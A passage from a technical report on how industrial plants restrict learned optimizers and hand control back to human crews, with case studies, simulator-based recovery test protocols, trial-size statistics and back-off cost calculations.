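Successful recoveries and lucky escapes are also hard to find because the danger can go unnoticed. The slide valve at Torrance probably leaked in 2012 as well, but investigators discovered this only by comparing the two standby periods after the explosion. Other refineries may have spent days with one barrier missing without anyone ever finding out.

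The same selection affects the lists of missing safeguards. Investigators look for what was absent before an explosion, and seldom check how many plants lacking the same safeguard have run for decades without exploding. CSB concluded that a Safe Park procedure could have prevented the Torrance explosion. The mechanism makes this plausible, but it can't be tested. To estimate how much such a procedure reduces the risk, refineries would have to record every standby and shutdown, including the uneventful ones, with readings for each barrier.

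## Reports from plants run by learned optimizers

Unlike accident investigations, which start from a failure, companies' reports on learned optimizers tend to describe ones that worked. These reports are still the best source on how plants confine an optimizer in practice, including who sets its limits and what takes over when it stops.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google started with a system that only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past sensor readings to predict a data centre's energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break a limit. In a test at one live data centre, the energy used for cooling fell by 40 percent.

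Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so Google let the next system act directly. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of many combinations of actions and sends the best combination to the cooling plant. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that they deliberately limited the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, even though this reduced the savings.

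Within that regime, an action has to pass several checks. The cloud software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards the doubtful ones. It then checks the rest against a list of constraints that the data centre's operators wrote. The on-site control system checks the chosen action against its own constraints before carrying it out, which should catch some errors in the cloud software.

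Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the system exits automatically if it violates a safety constraint. The site's ordinary automatic rules then take over, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. The crew therefore takes over a plant already run by a familiar controller, which is much easier than taking over one that needs manual control. Gamble and Gao don't report how often these transfers happened or how the plant behaved afterwards.

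Even within the narrower regime, the system entered unfamiliar states. It surprised one operator by using winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the total energy needed for cooling.

### Why the restriction did not simply cost ten points

Gamble and Gao report that the autonomous system's improvement rose from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. The 30 percent figure and the advisory system's 40 percent saving measure different things, so the ten-point gap between them does not show how much the restriction reduced performance.

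The 2016 figure is for total cooling energy. The 2018 figure is for kilowatts per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removal. Total cooling energy falls when the servers give off less heat, even if the plant is no more efficient.

The baselines also differ. Evans and Gao switched the recommendations on and off at one site. Gamble and Gao compared several data centres with their own history before AI control, but do not specify whether that history includes the period when operators were following recommendations. If a site had already saved 40 percent by following recommendations, a further 30 percent would bring the total to 58 percent, and the restricted system would look better than the advisory one.

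The same subtraction would give a loss from the restriction of 28 points at launch and 10 points nine months later, although Gamble and Gao were still planning to widen the boundaries. They attribute the rise in savings to additional data, but don't mention correcting for the weather, which changes a lot in nine months. To isolate the effect of the restriction, Google would have had to run the same software at the same site with wide and narrow boundaries on alternating days.

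### Two chiller plants with a proper comparison

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran a learned optimizer and the existing controller on alternate days at two cooling plants. They worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building-control systems. One plant cooled several university buildings, and the other a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The optimizer chose water temperatures, pump flows and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run.

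Each test lasted three months. The researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The optimizer used 9 percent less energy than the existing controller at the university and 13 percent less at the commercial complex. Trane had tuned the existing controller beforehand, so the savings against a typical plant might have been larger. The measured savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was near capacity and the optimizer had fewer choices.

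Trane and the building managers helped set 59 constraints on the optimizer's actions and 24 on sensor readings. The managers had never had to write down their limits so exactly. Some constraints conflicted, leaving the optimizer with no permitted action. Others were so tight that they ruled out actions the existing controller took routinely, and the team relaxed them. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities through a nested formula, which no operator could check at a glance.

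The optimizer could guarantee that its own actions stayed within limits, but it could only predict whether a sensor reading would. These predictions covered only the next 15 minutes and did not test whether the plant could return to a safe state. This may be enough for water temperatures that change slowly, but 15 minutes within limits would prove very little in a reactor that can run away.

Luo and colleagues kept the actions with the longest-lasting effects out of the learned model. A chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so a plant that had just stopped one might have to run without it for that long. Ordinary rules decided how many chillers to run. The optimizer also did not control the order in which they started, which could change only every few weeks. The researchers did this to make learning easier, but it would also help operators recover the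 plant, because they could undo most of the optimizer's actions within minutes.

Some chillers' temperature sensors read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The optimizer learned to set such a chiller to 47 °F, which gave 45 °F in the main pipe. An operator who took over would see a setpoint that appeared to break the limit. If a technician then recalibrated the sensors and left the setpoint unchanged, the main pipe would exceed the limit.

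The plant returned to the existing controller if the optimizer broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance, could not find a permitted action, or if either team was uneasy. Someone at Trane then had to flip a switch before the optimizer could resume. Because the two controllers alternated daily, each site must have had roughly 45 planned handovers from the optimizer to the existing controller. The researchers excluded the two hours after each handover from the analysis. This was right for comparing energy use, because it kept one controller's effects out of the other's results, but those hours would have shown how the plant behaves after an optimizer hands over control.

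*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to Google's. Others have since tried learned cooling control, including in the trials in two Chinese server rooms. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) mentions a system from the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute, for sites where cooling uses about 40 percent of the energy.

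### ENEOS: an exit that leads back to manual control

Unlike the cooling plants, the distillation column at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, had no automatic controller ready to take over the two valves that the optimizer moves. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Engineers had tried and failed to automate the valves with ordinary control loops and predictive control, so operators had worked them by hand.

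Yokogawa (2022) and JSR, which then owned the plant, describe introducing the optimizer cautiously. The team trained it on a simulator and checked its choices against past data, including data from periods when problems had occurred. Operators then entered its proposed valve positions themselves, and the team asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with the proposals. The optimizer moved the valves directly only after these steps, for 35 days in early 2022. JSR defined the control problem and assessed safety, and the plant's existing interlocks stayed in place.

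The companies had also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, but they give no details. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they can "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation", where the DCS is the plant's ordinary control system. In normal operation, operators had to adjust these two valves frequently by hand. Staff also say the software can move both valves at once, which a person cannot do. A crew that took over would therefore have to control the column differently than the optimizer does.

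In the same interviews, one of the staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa describes the 35 days as continuous, so the operators presumably left it running, but the calls suggest that some of them were unsure when they were allowed to take over. In an emergency, calling a manager would use up part of the time available for recovery.

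Staff now trust the optimizer completely and rate its reliability at "100%". They believe they can learn new ways to run the column by watching the optimizer. That may be true, but they would still have to learn to use those methods by hand.

Yokogawa and ENEOS report that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions fell by 40 percent compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the comparison covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant. They also report stable control over nearly a year in which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. This is good evidence that the optimizer can cope with weather, one of the main reasons for manual control in the past.

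Yokogawa's accounts of maintenance are harder to reconcile. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same control model stayed in use after modifications during a routine shutdown. The later interview article describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The two may refer to different shutdowns, or use "model" in different senses. This matters because a crew would want to know whether the optimizer it has learned to predict is still running.

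### Fadhili and Borouge: less for operators to do

Yokogawa (2025) installed several optimizers based on the same algorithm at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control the unit that uses a liquid called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, extended their control in three phases and relied on the plant's existing safety functions. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, the simulator tests covered how the optimizers behaved near their boundaries. Neither account explains who chose those boundaries or what operators would do if the optimizers stopped.

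Yokogawa reports that the unit used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less power. These are initial results from an installation still under detailed evaluation, and Yokogawa gives no baseline or time period. It also lists a significant decrease in manual intervention as a benefit, though by Bainbridge's argument the lost practice is a drawback.

Honeywell (2026) describes Experion Cognition as control-room software that makes recommendations and automated decisions, both to optimize production and to handle abnormal situations. The petrochemical company Borouge tested it at its Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. Honeywell expects it to widen each operator's area of responsibility and to let less experienced operators run plants as knowledgeably as veterans. If the software stopped during an upset, those operators would have more of the plant to recover and less experience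 to draw on. Honeywell's announcement does not cover the limits on the software's actions or how operators would take over.

In several pilots, the software made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. That much warning could help a crew. In the one-variable reactor, a crew has 6.9 minutes between the alarm at 5 K and the point where full cooling is no longer enough, so a crew that needs ten minutes would succeed with five more. But if the reactor was already 4 K above normal when its controller failed, the alarm would sound just over two minutes later, and the software could give five minutes' warning only by predicting the failure before it happened. An average also doesn't show the cases that matter most, those with the shortest warning or none.

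The published gains for Borouge are projections. In *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), Borouge says the trial showed the "potential" for up to 20 percent more efficiency, 20 percent less downtime and up to 15 percent lower operating costs.

### Evonik: operators review each recommendation

Oxeno, a business of the German chemical company Evonik, uses learned models at sites in Marl and Antwerp. One application is the distillation of 1-butene, which takes a lot of energy because the other substances in the mixture are so similar to it. The models recommend operating conditions on a dashboard, and operators decide whether to make each change, as with DeepThermal.

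Evonik trained the models on more than a million simulated operating scenarios because the plants' records covered only a fraction of the possible states. The models can therefore recommend conditions under which no crew has run the plant. According to Evonik, the models also help balance product quality against energy use, so part of the saving may come from a smaller back-off.

If the dashboard fails, the plant stays at settings that the operators entered themselves. They know which changes led there and can reverse them, although reversing them becomes harder after weeks of small steps into unfamiliar conditions. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reports that Evonik is developing a way to send the results to the plant's control systems automatically. Operators would then lose that knowledge unless the system showed them each change and the reason for it.

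Evonik reports about 6 percent less steam, more than 8.8 percent lower carbon dioxide emissions and a long-term potential of 9 to 18 percent. Chemical Processing describes the 6 percent as an average reduction in daily steam use after the dashboard came into use in late 2024. Evonik itself uses specific steam consumption, which normally means steam per tonne of product. The two measures agree only if production stayed about the same, because a plant that makes less also uses less steam per day.

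### The deployments compared

| Deployment and what it moves | Who set the limits | Control after an exit | Claimed gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres: cooling equipment | Google, including its operators | Automatic rules on site | 12 percent, rising to about 30 percent, less energy per unit of cooling (Gamble and Gao) | The sites' own history |
| Two chiller plants: temperatures, flows, pumps and towers | Trane, building managers and researchers | The existing rule-based controller | 9 and 13 percent less energy (Luo and colleagues) | The existing controller on alternate days |
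| ENEOS: two valves on a distillation column | JSR defined the task; existing interlocks | Operators work the valves by hand | 40 percent less steam (Yokogawa and ENEOS) | Steam previously used to hold the level |
| Aramco Fadhili: acid gas removal | Not stated; existing safety functions | Not stated | 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam, 5 percent less power (Yokogawa) | Not stated |
| Borouge Ruwais: control-room decisions | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 20 percent more efficiency, as a potential (Borouge) | Not stated |
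| Evonik: recommendations only | Product specifications; operators decide | Operators carry on as before | About 6 percent less steam (Evonik) | Before the dashboard |

None of these accounts includes measurements of a crew recovering the plant. The table has the least published detail about exits for Fadhili and Borouge, the two most recent systems that act without an operator's approval. Both plants handle flammable materials.

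### How much the reports can prove

The reports show that a plant can restrict a learned optimizer and still save energy. Luo and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, because they compared the optimizer with a well-tuned controller in similar conditions, under 83 constraints. Google's results also support this, though less precisely. The reports offer some reassurance to owners who fear that any restriction would make an optimizer worthless.

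The size of the savings is less certain. Apart from the chiller study, most comparisons are with an earlier period, when the weather, feed or equipment condition may have been different. Companies also choose which results to publish. Suppose 20 plants install an optimizer that has no effect, and ordinary variation changes each plant's measured energy use by a standard deviation of 5 percent. The largest measured saving will typically be about 9 percent, and the plant that recorded it is the most likely to publish its result. Variation of this size could explain Evonik's 6 percent but hardly the 40 percent at ENEOS.

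The reports provide even less evidence about recovery. If faults that require a takeover occur at random, once a year on average, the chance of having none is 91 percent over 35 days and 37 percent over a year. The ENEOS column's first 35 days would therefore probably have looked just as smooth if its operators had lost the ability to run it by hand. Companies also have little reason to publish a takeover that went badly, and they may consider a successful one too ordinary to mention.

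Plants with optimizers could collect this evidence by scheduling handovers. If the ENEOS operators ran the column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, they would get regular practice and the plant would record 12 takeovers a year, while losing only about 1 percent of the annual steam saving. At that rate, collecting the 29 straight successes needed to support a nine-in-ten success rate would take almost two and a half years. The result would still apply only to the easiest kind of takeover, where the crew knows the time in advance and nothing else has failed.

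## Simulator experiments: testing whether crews can recover chosen states

Scheduled handovers on a running plant test only easy takeovers, because nobody would deliberately break a pump to test the crew. An operator training simulator, which connects a dynamic model of the plant to a copy of the control-room displays, allows much harder tests. An engineer can start the simulator in any state the model covers, make any equipment fail, and let the crew lose control of the simulated plant.

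Researchers have run many simulator experiments testing whether crews can recover from ordinary upsets. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiments that started from states chosen by an optimizer. The existing studies are therefore more useful for designing such a test than for predicting its result.

### Three faults in a formaldehyde plant

In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues asked 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to handle three faults on a simulated formaldehyde plant.

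The easiest fault disabled the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank, so the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. A harder one cut off the tank's main nitrogen supply. The participant had to switch to a backup that started slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. The hardest was a cooling fault that only a field operator could repair. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for the 18 minutes before the repair, during a flood of alarms.

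The volunteers worked in four groups of 23. The first had no added support. The second had an alarm system that filtered out less important alarms. The third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had AI advice as well. According to *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which used the same simulator, this advice could include the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm.

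The researchers used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the measured variables depend on one another, to estimate each group's chance of success from 87 participants' data.

| Fault | No added support | Alarm filtering | Filtering and on-screen procedures | Filtering, on-screen procedures and AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control | 99 percent | 99 percent | 99 percent | 98 percent |
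| Nitrogen supply | 69 percent | 87 percent | 86 percent | 91 percent |
| Reactor cooling | 22 percent | 52 percent | 36 percent | 31 percent |

The choice of fault affected recovery more than the support did. People who almost always saved the tank lost the reactor about half the time or more, so a recovery rate averaged over all three faults would have meant very little.

The effect of the AI advice is less clear. It helped participants react and recover faster from both tank faults, but made no significant difference to success with the reactor. A second statistical model, logistic regression, reversed part of the ranking for the reactor fault. It estimated success at 31 percent without support, 38 percent with alarm filtering alone, and 45 percent with full support. But that model gives the level of support a single coefficient, so it can hardly show success rising and then falling as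 support increases. The groups were also small. With 23 people, a measured rate near 50 percent could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low. A direct comparison of error rates supports the finding that alarm filtering helps, but the order of the other two groups is uncertain.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that AI advice on this simulator could improve performance and reduce workload, but that operators who depended on it too much could become less aware of what the plant was doing. So if the advice might fail together with the optimizer, for example because both run on one server, the crew should take the recovery test without it.

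Amazu and colleagues also looked for predictors of success. In their Bayesian network, the number of alarms was the best predictor, while the time a participant took to switch a controller to manual had no predictive value. Taking manual control quickly is therefore not a reliable sign that an operator will recover the plant.

### Successes that looked like failures

Some participants succeed without showing much sign of understanding the fault. In *Performance Monitoring of Control Room Operators through Eye Gaze Analysis*, Bhavsar, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2015) tracked the gaze of students with a background in control theory as each did ten tasks on a simulated ethanol plant. The students controlled the disturbance in 91 percent of the tasks, but nearly 12 percent of the successful operators had gaze patterns much like those of operators who failed. These successful operators paid less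 attention to the variables that the disturbance directly affected.

Other studies by the same group also linked gaze to understanding. In *Eye gaze movement studies of control room operators*, Sharma, Bhavsar and colleagues studied 72 participants and found signs of learning and awareness in where they looked. In *Understanding Cognitive Behavior in Collaborative Control Rooms through Eye Tracking* (Altaf, Maiti and colleagues, 2024), four postgraduates had to correct a disturbance in a distillation column's reflux, the liquid returned to the top of the column. The two who spent almost half their time on irrelevant information took longer, at 127 and 130 seconds, than the two who spent more than 70 percent of their time on relevant information. Four people are too few to establish a general pattern.

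Some of the odd successes among Bhavsar's students were probably luck, and those students might have failed on a slightly different fault. Experimenters can look for lucky recoveries without an eye tracker by asking the crew afterwards what they thought had failed and why they chose each action.

### Licensed crews at Halden

The Halden Project in Norway studies nuclear operators in realistic simulators. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews on realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. They wanted to know whether more automation improves routine work but worsens performance when the automation fails. A review of earlier experiments had concluded that this trade-off exists, but they considered the evidence weak for complex work. They did not find the trade-off themselves, although critics dispute whether their methods could support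 that conclusion. Experiments on simpler tasks support Bainbridge's argument, but the size of the effect for professional crews remains uncertain.

Bye (2020), in *Experiments performed in Halden simulators*, drew on three studies to argue that the roles within a crew affect its performance, and that new technology affects performance partly through the crew's working practices. Results from a single operator may therefore not apply to a whole crew. According to a Halden Project (2024) presentation, the project's researchers have more recently studied automation failure in small experiments with single operators. Such experiments are easier to arrange, but plant managers who want to know whether their night shift could recover from an optimizer's failure should test that crew, including the field operator.

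### A test protocol

An engineer could test an optimizer's proposed operating region as follows.

1. Sample the starting states. Run the optimizer on the simulator through a year's range of feeds, weather and prices, and draw states at random from those it chooses. Include some permitted states that it has not yet visited, because new prices may take it there.
2. Take extra samples from the edges, especially corners where several constraints are active. Record how often the optimizer would really be in each part of the region.
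3. Freeze the simulator in each chosen state and save everything, including vessel temperatures, compositions and the accumulated errors in the PID controllers. Give the crew the trends and shift notes that they would have in the plant.
4. Restart the simulator and remove the optimizer. In some trials, leave the valve loops holding their last setpoints, with nothing else wrong. In others, add a fault such as a stopped pump or a false temperature reading. Choose the order at random.
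5. Score the time to reach a safe state, every limit crossed on the way, and the final state. After the crew declares the plant safe, keep the simulator running to see whether it stays safe.

The last step would reveal when a crew wrongly believes the unit is safely parked, as people at Torrance did for almost two days.

Each fault also needs some trials that start from a state the crew knows well. If crews fail equally often from familiar and unfamiliar states, keeping the optimizer closer to familiar operation won't help, and the plant needs better alarms, procedures or automatic protection. Running each case with a good automatic controller first can save crew time, because if the controller can't recover the plant, the engineer can exclude that state without testing a crew on it.

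Extra samples from the edges distort the overall average, so the engineer has to weight the results. Suppose crews succeed in 48 of 50 trials from the middle of the region and 30 of 50 from its edges. The raw success rate is 78 percent. If the optimizer would spend only a tenth of its time near the edges, the weighted rate is

0.9 × 96 percent + 0.1 × 60 percent = 92.4 percent

The weighted rate estimates how often a takeover at a random time would succeed. It may give the edges too little weight, since takeovers are more likely when the plant is already behaving oddly. In this example, an optimizer limited to states with at least a 90 percent chance of recovery should stay away from the edges, whatever the weighted rate.

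### How many trials a claim needs

If crews succeed with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n trials succeed is pⁿ. To claim a success rate of at least p with 95 percent confidence, an engineer needs enough trials that an unbroken run of successes would be unlikely at any lower rate:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(p)

For p = 0.95 this gives 58.4, so the test needs 59 trials. For p = 0.90 it gives 28.4, so the test needs 29. A test that allows one failure needs more trials.

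| Success rate to be shown | Trials if none fails | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 14 | 22 |
| 90 percent | 29 | 46 |
| 95 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 99 percent | 299 | 473 |

Good crews can easily fail this test. Crews that succeed 99 percent of the time have only a 55 percent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. At 98 percent, the chance is 30 percent. A plant should therefore choose a test plan that allows one or two failures before it runs the first trial. If it instead restarts the test after each failure, it will eventually pass by luck. Crews with a true success rate of 90 percent have about a 5 percent chance of passing a 29-trial test, but a 38 percent chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

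The result applies to the sampled mixture of states as a whole. If a tenth of the trials start in a dangerous region where crews fail half the time, and crews always succeed elsewhere, the overall success rate is 95 percent. The engineer needs 29 or 59 trials in that region to make a claim about it. Each fault also needs its own set of trials, so ten faults at the 95 percent level would take 590 trials. At an hour each, that is almost 15 forty-hour weeks on the simulator.

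### Why repeated trials by the same crews count for less

Few plants have 59 crews. A plant with five crews could run 12 trials with each to get 60 results, but the results would not be independent. A crew that misunderstands the cooling system will probably misunderstand it in every trial, while a good crew will keep succeeding. Crews also learn from one trial to the next and talk to each other afterwards.

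A common approximation divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per crew and ρ is the correlation between results from the same crew. With m = 12 and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 4.3, so 60 trials carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. If none fails, they support a claim of about 81 percent instead of 95. If each crew either always succeeds or always fails, the 60 trials are worth only five. The engineer can't estimate ρ from a test without failures and has to take it from other experiments or assume a cautious value.

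*HMM-based models of control room operator's cognition during process abnormalities* (2022) reports training experiments in which 10 participants performed 486 tasks. With ρ = 0.3, those tasks would estimate a success rate in the wider population about as precisely as 32 independent tasks. The study examined how individuals learn, and many tasks per person help with that.

If the plant's managers only want to know about their own five crews, they do not have to generalize to others, but they do have to test each crew separately, because pooled results from four good crews and a poor one could still look good. Showing a 90 percent success rate for every crew would take 29 trials each, or 145 in all, and the crews would gain so much practice that the later trials would no longer represent a first encounter. The evidence also goes out of date as people leave and skills fade.

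### Spending crew time near the boundary

Many trials provide almost no new information because their outcomes are predictable. In the one-variable reactor, if heating and cooling stop, nearly every crew will succeed from 1 K above normal and fail from 9 K above. Adaptive sampling uses the results so far to choose starting states where the outcome is still in doubt.

For one variable, the rule can be very simple. The engineer raises the starting temperature by 0.1 K after each success and lowers it by 0.9 K after each failure. At the temperature where 90 percent of crews succeed, the average change is zero:

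0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The starting temperature therefore tends to settle around that point, which is about 3.2 K with the response times from the earlier timing example. With several variables, a program can fit a statistical model of the success rate and pick the state where another trial would most reduce uncertainty about the boundary.

Adaptive trials do not satisfy the 59-trial rule, because the program chose them deliberately and many are meant to be near failure. The engineer should use them to draw a boundary, move it inward by a margin, and confirm the smaller region with new random trials.

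A model of the crew can save more time by running thousands of simulated recoveries first. It can be as crude as a controller that waits ten minutes and then moves one valve at a time. *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries* (Balaji, Shahab and colleagues, 2023) describes a much more detailed model, built on ACT-R, a general computer model of human perception, memory and action. The simulated operator has 48 rules for tasks such as noticing an alarm, finding the variable that caused it, opening its trend and trying a valve. It tends to repeat actions that worked before. If it does not correct a disturbance within two minutes, the plant shuts down.

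Balaji and colleagues ran 426 trials with this model and compared its gaze with that of 10 people who completed 110 similar tasks. The gaze patterns were similar, which suggests that the model's search for information is realistic. But similar gaze doesn't show that the model succeeds and fails in the same states as people, because people with similar gaze patterns can have different outcomes. Some of Bhavsar's students succeeded with gaze patterns typical of failure.

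A crew model should serve only to choose which states to test, and all the evidence for the final claim should come from real crews. If the model misplaces the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states, tests concentrated near the predicted boundary could miss the real one. Choosing the states at random for perhaps a fifth of the crew trials would help reveal such an error.

### When the simulator is wrong

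Engineers usually tune a simulator to match normal operation, where they have the most data. The states an optimizer chooses, and the path back from them, may lie well outside that range. In the one-variable reactor, suppose the simulator uses a growth rate of 0.1 per minute but the true rate is 0.12. A crew that needs ten minutes to respond could recover the simulated reactor from up to 3.7 K above normal, but the real reactor from only up to 2.5 K.

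The problem is worse if the optimizer learned on the same simulator, because the model errors that led it to choose a state would also make recovery from that state easier for the crews being tested.

Engineers can compare the simulator with records of past trips, start-ups and upsets, which cover more extreme conditions than ordinary running. They can also vary uncertain quantities between trials, such as heat exchanger fouling or valve leakage, and require crews to succeed across the whole range. If possible, they should test crews on a model the optimizer never trained on. Where no data or independent model can support the simulation of a state, engineers should keep the optimizer out of that state, even if every crew succeeded in the simulator.

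### When the crew expects a fault

In the formaldehyde experiments, the tank faults began 60 seconds after the start, but an operator in a plant might have watched an optimizer run smoothly for three weeks before a fault. If expecting a fault helps a crew start cooling the one-variable reactor after seven minutes instead of ten, the measured edge of the recoverable region will be 5.0 K when the real edge is 3.7 K.

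The direct remedy is to run long simulator shifts in which the optimizer stops at an unpredictable time or not at all. If only one shift in four includes a takeover, 59 takeovers require 236 shifts. An option that needs less simulator time is to use the plant's alarm log to measure how long operators take to respond to unexpected alarms during ordinary shifts. If they take three minutes longer than in the simulator, the engineer can let the simulated fault develop for three minutes before the crew enters the room. This corrects for late detection but not for the confusion a real surprise causes.

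### When students stand in for operators

Most of the process-plant experiments used students because operators are hard to recruit. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators*, a study of nuclear work, used 23 male college students for this reason and acknowledges that the results may not apply to licensed operators.

The success rate of students is not a safe lower or upper limit on that of operators. Students know less about the plant, which should make them worse at diagnosis. But they have often just studied the relevant procedure, while an operator with ten years' experience may apply a habit that is wrong in the optimizer's new state.

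A plant can first test students to find faults in the displays and scoring, then test its operators. The NRC similarly ran three large experiments on novices in its research on common control-room tasks, then a fourth on formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. Studies can also recruit working operators, as Noah and Rothrock (2015) did in *Using eye tracking for live measures of workload*, which tested 48 from a major refinery.

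### When nothing is at stake

A crew can shut down a simulated plant without losing any production. In a real plant, people may hesitate to shut down. The managers at Torrance did, partly because restarting from a full shutdown would take longer. A simulator test may therefore overestimate a crew's ability to recover the plant if an early shutdown is the best response. It may also encourage crews to take risks they would never take with real equipment.

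Paying participants for performance can restore a little of the pressure. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports an experiment in simulated air traffic control that offered each of 204 students a bonus of 5 to 20 Australian dollars for good performance. A plant could subtract points for lost production, and more for crossing a limit, so that crews face a choice similar to the real one. Someone could also play a manager who phones to ask whether the shutdown is really necessary.

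None of this reproduces the fear of an explosion, but the engineer can compare how soon crews shut down the simulator with how soon they shut down the plant in past upsets. If they act ten minutes earlier in the simulator, the scoring should include a trial with the shutdown delayed by ten minutes.

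## Economic calculations: what a narrower operating region costs

Simulator trials can show which states a crew can recover the plant from, but keeping an optimizer within those states usually reduces profit. Since the early 1990s, engineers have calculated the cost of back-off, the margin a plant keeps from its operating limits to allow for disturbances. They can use the same method to calculate the cost of the extra margin operators need.

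### The price of a step back from a limit

Suppose an optimizer minimizes a cost J subject to a limit, g(x) ≤ c, and let J\*(c) be the lowest cost it can reach. If the constraint is active, relaxing the limit slightly lowers the cost at a rate λ:

dJ\*/dc = −λ

This rate is the constraint's shadow price, also called its Lagrange multiplier. If engineers hold the plant a distance b inside the limit, the lowest cost becomes

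J\*(c − b) ≈ J\*(c) + λb

so the lost profit is about λb, the shadow price times the back-off. With several active constraints, the products add up. Most optimization programs report the shadow prices along with the solution.

Suppose the one-variable reactor makes more product when it runs hotter, and each extra kelvin earns $50 an hour. If nothing disturbed the reactor, the optimizer would run it at the edge of the viability kernel, 10 K above normal. Running it at 9 K above normal instead costs $50 an hour, or $400,000 over a year of 8,000 operating hours.

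The rule is exact only for very small steps. In a convex problem, where marginal returns never increase as a limit relaxes, each further step back costs at least as much as the one before, so the plant loses at least λb. For a large step, it is safer to solve the problem again with the tighter limit and compare the two costs.

### Back-off for disturbances

If a variable's fluctuations around its setpoint are normally distributed with a standard deviation σ, engineers set the back-off as a multiple of it:

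b = kσ

| k | Share of time beyond an upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent |
| 1 | 16 percent |
| 2 | 2.3 percent |
| 3 | 0.13 percent |

*Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes* (Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad, 2014) uses k = 2 for 95 percent confidence and suggests a larger k for limits that the plant must almost never cross. In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020), a learned controller with its back-offs set to zero violated almost 50 percent of the constraints in one case study, which is close to the prediction in the table's first row.

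Better control saves money because it reduces the standard deviation, σ. If σ for the reactor's temperature is 0.5 K, a back-off of 2σ is 1 K. A controller that halves σ reduces the back-off to 0.5 K, so the optimizer can move from 9 to 9.5 K, which earns another $200,000 a year.

When the fluctuations are not normally distributed, engineers can find the back-off by simulation. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) tightens the limits given to the learning program and uses repeated random simulations to find the smallest sufficient back-offs. *Economic plant-wide control design with backoff estimations using internal model control* adds an allowance for errors in the plant model.

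### The extra back-off for people

The back-off for disturbances assumes that the controller keeps working, while the back-off for human recovery covers the time after it stops, so it depends on how fast the plant deteriorates and how long the crew takes to respond. For the reactor, with a crew that needs ten minutes to respond, the boundary is 3.7 K, well below the 9 K that is enough for disturbances.

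Improving the controller does not move the crew's boundary, and it may make recovery harder. If heating and cooling stop at 9 K, the crew has about a minute before full cooling is no longer enough. At 9.5 K, where the better controller makes it profitable to operate, the crew has half a minute.

The two kinds of back-off also add together, because the crew has to recover the plant from the actual temperature when the controller fails, which may be above the setpoint. To keep the reactor below 3.7 K through ordinary fluctuations of up to 1 K, the setpoint would have to be 2.7 K.

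Engineers could find the combined back-off by simulation, as they do for disturbances, if they switched off the optimizer at random moments and had a simulated crew respond late. The published back-off studies covered here all assume that the plant runs either with a controller throughout or without one throughout, so they don't calculate the cost of the margin that human operators need to recover the plant.

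### Published costs of back-off

According to Nabil and colleagues, Narraway, Perkins and Barton (1991) used the largest disturbance over a range of frequencies to calculate the back-off a plant needs, then compared plant designs by the profit left after back-off. They assumed that the controller holds the measured variables perfectly. Bottari, Marchetti and Marchetti, in *Self-Optimizing Steady-State Back-Off Approach for Control Structure Selection*, warn that this assumption sets the back-off of the controlled variables to zero during upsets, so engineers have to recalculate it with a realistic controller. Assuming that operators respond instantly would likewise set the back-off for human recovery to zero.

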